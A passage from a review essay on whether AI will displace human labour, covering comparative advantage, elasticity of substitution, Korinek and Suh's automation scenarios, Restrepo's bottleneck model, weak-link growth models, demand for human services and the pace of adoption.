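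Even if Shipper is right that no AI ever pursues a goal that a person didn't give it, those goals can be narrow or broad. "Rewrite this program" requires an engineer who has decided on a rewrite, but "keep our customers satisfied at the lowest cost" lets the AI decide what needs doing. A company of 1,000 people might have 100 who decide what the others should do. If AI takes over the other 900 jobs, employment falls by 90 per cent. If it can also work out the intermediate goals, five directors might be enough, and employment falls by 99.5 per cent even though people still set the overall goal.

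Setting a goal doesn't guarantee an income any more than choosing a kitchen design does. Shipper adds that many more people would attempt rewrites if they were cheap, and that experts would then have to sort out the results. That may well happen, but it depends on whether the number of attempts grows faster than the need for help with each one falls, which the premise about goals doesn't settle.

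*If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* makes a similar argument, using American job data as evidence. Over two decades, occupations with the traits of management added 20 million jobs, while the rest added 5 million. Among occupations exposed to AI, those that involved a lot of deciding and directing tended to pay more. This shows that such work has been valuable, but the data end before most companies used agents, and the managers were mostly directing other people. If AI replaces those people, it isn't clear that firms will need as many managers.

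### Comparative advantage

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, objects that being better at everything isn't a reason to do everything. An hour that a machine spends on one task is an hour it can't spend on another, so it should do the tasks where its lead is greatest. In Hendrickson's version, people do a task whenever

wage / human output per hour < cost of computing / AI output per unit of computing

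Suppose a person can make two customer calls or write one market analysis in an hour, while a machine can make four calls or write 100 analyses. The machine is better at both. But it gives up 25 analyses for every call, and the person gives up only half an analysis, so the person should make the calls.

If an hour of machine time costs $100, and a machine can make four calls or write 100 analyses in that hour, each call costs $25 and each analysis costs $1. A firm will pay up to $50 an hour for a person who can make two calls in that time. If there are more people than calls to make, competition could push the wage down to $1 an hour, which people could also earn by writing analyses.

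Now suppose firms build so many machines that an hour of machine time costs $1. The person has the same comparative advantage as before and still has a job, but a firm will pay them at most 50 cents an hour.

Fifty cents would buy as much from the machines as $50 did before, since a call would now cost 25 cents and an analysis one cent. But a worker could afford much less of anything that didn't get cheaper. If food and rent still cost $20 a day, the worker could earn that in 24 minutes at the old wage but would need 40 hours at the new one.

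Hendrickson accepts that wages will fall relative to the cost of computing, and that comparative advantage is little comfort to people living at subsistence level. But running more agents also raises demand for computing, which pushes its price up, and cheap labour encourages firms to invent tasks for people. The rising price of computing protects wages only while computing stays scarce. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes this condition explicit, arguing that people could keep good jobs if AI faces a limit that they don't, such as a cap on the energy and land that data centres can use. Without such a limit, AI could take the land and energy that people need.

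Comparative advantage therefore supports a weak form of the employment claim. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, we can't infer from it what people will earn, how many jobs there will be or who gains. Nor can we infer that people will oversee AI. If machines become far better than people at finding errors but only slightly better at making calls, comparative advantage is a reason to take people off checking.

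### How easily AI can replace labour

Economists often summarise the dispute with one number, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 0.5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5.

To see why it matters, suppose that machines and labour start out equally important and that

output = (½ × machines^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

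The table shows what happens to the wage, which starts at 100, and to labour's share of income as the number of machines grows.

| Machines per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wage 100, share 50% | Wage 100, share 50% | Wage 100, share 50% |
| 10 | Wage 331, share 91% | Wage 208, share 24% | Wage 100, share 9% |
| 100 | Wage 392, share 99% | Wage 550, share 9% | Wage 100, share 1% |

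When the elasticity is below 1, labour is the scarce input and most of the gains go to workers; when it is above 1, most go to the owners of machines. In the table, the wage rises more than fivefold at an elasticity of 2, even as labour's share collapses, so *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* goes too far in treating a value above 1 as the start of a post-work world. Adding machines of the same kind never lowers the wage in this model. Wages fall when machines become able to do new tasks, which changes the formula.

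The same article cites estimates by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity in American manufacturing at between 0.5 and 0.7 since 1970. That would be good news for workers if it applied to AI. But those factories were using machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes production after AGI as

output = technology × F(capital, labour + machines)

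Here "machines" means AI computing and robots that can do anything a worker can. A firm can add them to its workforce, so the elasticity of substitution between them and labour is infinite, regardless of the elasticity between workers and the firm's other equipment. We can't infer from past estimates how close AI will come to being a perfect substitute for labour.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

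*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can collapse even when tasks complement one another and AI cannot yet do all of them. In the paper's model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and only people can do the rest.

In a simple version, machines and people are equally productive at any task both can do, workers can switch tasks freely, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The wage starts at 1.

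| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if machines have 3 times the workforce's capacity | Wage if machines have 9 times its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, people concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, and automation makes those tasks more valuable. Eventually there are more people than those tasks need, so some have to compete with machines. Since workers can switch jobs, everyone's wage then falls to what a machine would earn. In the example, this happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches the machines' share of total capacity, which is 75 per cent in the second column and 90 per cent in the third.

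Building more machines delays the collapse, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They simulate four ways it could go:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks each period, but never all of them | Keep rising, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
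| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Burst, then a long tail | Many tasks soon, hard ones much later | Collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

Output grows around ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios as under business as usual. The five-year and 20-year periods come from a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, and his forecast about radiologists is a good reason not to rely on it. The more useful result is that an economy can go through a long period of rising wages, a collapse and a recovery without reaching full automation, so no one could tell from rising or falling wages which path it was on.

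Korinek and Suh also respond to the view that oversight will be a lasting new kind of work. They break jobs down into very small tasks that correspond to basic functions of the brain, so a new job made up of old functions is safe only as long as machines can't perform them. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI.

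### When computing can do all essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines the very long run, assuming that AGI can do any work given enough computing and that the supply of computing keeps growing. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottleneck work, while the arts and hospitality are probably supplementary.

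In this model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might lead us to expect people to keep some of it to themselves. If only people did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, so sooner or later it would be worth using machines for that task too. In the earlier example, if customers wanted more calls than people could make, machines would make the rest.

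The wage in bottleneck work then equals the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. In supplementary work it is lower, because otherwise somebody would automate that too. Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop growing with the economy. Suppose it would take 10 units of computing to replicate everyone's work and the economy has 90 units. Labour's share of income is then at most 10 per cent. If the economy's computing grows to 990 units, that maximum falls to 1 per cent, although nobody's wage has changed.

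This result for wages is closer to Korinek and Suh's collapse than it seems. In the example based on their model, full automation leaves wages well below their peak but no lower than they were before machines could do any tasks.

Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human input or guidance, so the model rules out any need for human oversight from the start. Catalini and colleagues reply that human verification would still be the bottleneck. But if AGI can do all work, it can also verify. Their reply therefore works only if there are some checks AI can't do, and in that case it isn't yet AGI in Restrepo's sense.

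People may keep other kinds of essential work for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) discusses the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics. If physical tasks are expensive enough to automate, people can keep doing them for a very long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. That would help plumbers and carers much more than people who check reports, because checking a report takes relatively little computing.

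### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect a much slower transition. They treat tasks as weak links, so, as in Kremer's O-ring model, doing one task extremely well can't make up for doing another badly. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, an unlimited supply of the tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies total output by

1 / (1 − s)

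Unlimited output of something that accounts for 2 per cent of spending makes the economy only about 2 per cent richer. If the unlimited tasks account for half of spending, output doubles, and if they account for 90 per cent, it rises tenfold. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that still limit output, are gone. Choosing which matrix to invert is one such task, because people still do it even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

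The model draws on American economic history. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, within a given task, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Most of the benefit of automation has therefore come from handing tasks to machines that then keep improving. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's paper output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

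Weak links are a good reason to expect human work to stay valuable while it stays scarce, but we can't use them to predict how long that will be. The past rate of automation may also be a poor guide if AI can learn many tasks at once. The last task left to humans could just as well be plumbing as oversight.

### Customers who want a person

Some work might stay human because customers are paying for a person to do it. Imas opens *What will be scarce?* with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. He expects work to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of the product, as in teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality.

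A similar mechanism operated when farming became more productive. About 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and less than 2 per cent are today. Food became cheaper, and people spent the money they saved on other things. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom Imas cites, attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. If AI makes people richer and the rich prefer services with a human element, demand for human work will grow. Imas ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a print made by a person but only 21 per cent to one made by AI.

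Philip Trammell, whose essay on labour as a luxury Imas discusses, is not convinced, and notes in a comment on the article that the rich spend more than the poor on artisanal goods and seem to have done so since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share we spend on human performers is close to zero. People keep inventing new products, and much of the extra money goes on those. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly points out that television largely replaced bards, though its author holds this view only weakly.

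Performers are too narrow a comparison, since the sectors Imas has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans. But that number doesn't show how many customers value having a person do the work, because machines can't yet do most of those jobs. Restrepo asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew you perfectly and was always available did the job better. Some people surely would, but we can't tell how many from the price of art prints.

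Who has the money also matters. If we ignore saving and taxes, labour's share of income is the share of all spending that goes on human work. Suppose workers spend 30 per cent of their income on human services and the owners of machines spend 10 per cent. If everything else is automated, labour's share settles at 12.5 per cent. If it was 50 per cent before and the economy has grown tenfold, workers earn two and a half times as much as they used to. If the economy has only doubled, their income has halved.

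Imas claims that labour's share of income will remain substantial, though not that it will stay as high as it is now. This is probably the best argument that people will still have jobs in a world where AI can do everything, but it counts against the claim that automation raises demand for human oversight. He writes that the durable jobs "won't be about monitoring AI systems or prompt engineering", because he regards that work as transitional.

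Decisions that society wants a person to make may be an exception. Korinek and Suh call jobs that people reserve for humans "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. A judge who has to approve an AI's draft ruling would be both an overseer and a nostalgic worker, and would keep the job even if the AI made fewer mistakes.

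### How soon this could matter

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that real clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

Suppose a later agent completed 35 per cent of projects. Failures would fall from 97.5 to 65 in every 100 projects. If a person had to redo each failed project, clients would need to commission 50 per cent more projects to keep the amount of that work the same. Someone would also have to work out which projects had failed, and every project would still start with a brief from a client, which is the part Shipper expects people to keep.

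*AI 2027* (2025), a prominent scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI that overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning better than the best people at every cognitive task, by the end of that year.

Narayanan thinks such milestones matter less than people assume. In a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the main barriers are outside the laboratory. Firms have to reorganise, regulators have to change rules, and AI needs access to knowledge that professionals have never written down. When electricity arrived, factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric ones and gained little. Redesigning factories around electricity took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to take decades too, and says the equivalent redesign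 has barely begun even in software.

Both could be right, since AI could become that capable long before most firms reorganise around it. But slow adoption affects how people lose work more than whether they lose it. If AI took over an occupation evenly over 40 years, and its workers had 40-year careers and were evenly spread in age, the jobs would disappear about as fast as people retired. Nobody would have to be laid off, but nobody would be hired either. If the takeover took ten years, three-quarters of the workers would have to leave before retirement.

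New firms may also move faster than old ones. Banks were slow to change their branches, but customers with smartphones didn't have to wait for them. An insurer might take 20 years to reorganise around AI but lose its customers within five years to a company that started with no claims staff. Regulation would slow this in insurance and medicine, but probably not in market research.

### What developers choose to build

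Unger and Narayanan argue that whether AI complements people depends partly on what developers try to build. Most current agents are black boxes that deliver a result without a usable account of how they reached it. Unger and Narayanan propose "white-box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person can step in while the work is under way. They also want agents fast enough to work with in real time, since somebody who waits 20 minutes for each answer is delegating rather than collaborating.

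Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs that no engineer could read, leaving engineers with little to add. In reality, agents write code that people can inspect and change, partly because public repositories record how programmers built their software step by step. Law and medicine have no such public record, so Unger and Narayanan want developers to collect one. They acknowledge that companies are already collecting this kind of data to automate the same jobs.

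White-box agents would lower the cost of checks, which could keep some of them worthwhile for longer. In the earlier example from Huang and colleagues, a check on an agent that was right 95 per cent of the time cost 0.5 and returned 0.2, so a better design would have to cut the cost by more than 60 per cent to make the check worthwhile. If the agent were right 99 per cent of the time, the cut would have to be more than 92 per cent. Better design can therefore delay the point at which checks stop being worthwhile, but it would have to keep improving as fast as the agents do.

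Design also can't make people useful where they have nothing to add, as chess players found. It helps most where people know something the AI doesn't or where the right answer depends on what they want. Elsewhere, firms would keep people involved only if customers paid extra for it or the law required it. In the keynote, Narayanan says that an economy where AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, because it would harm human dignity and democracy. He says that preventing it will take policy and politics. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers significant gains in an AGI scenario, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.
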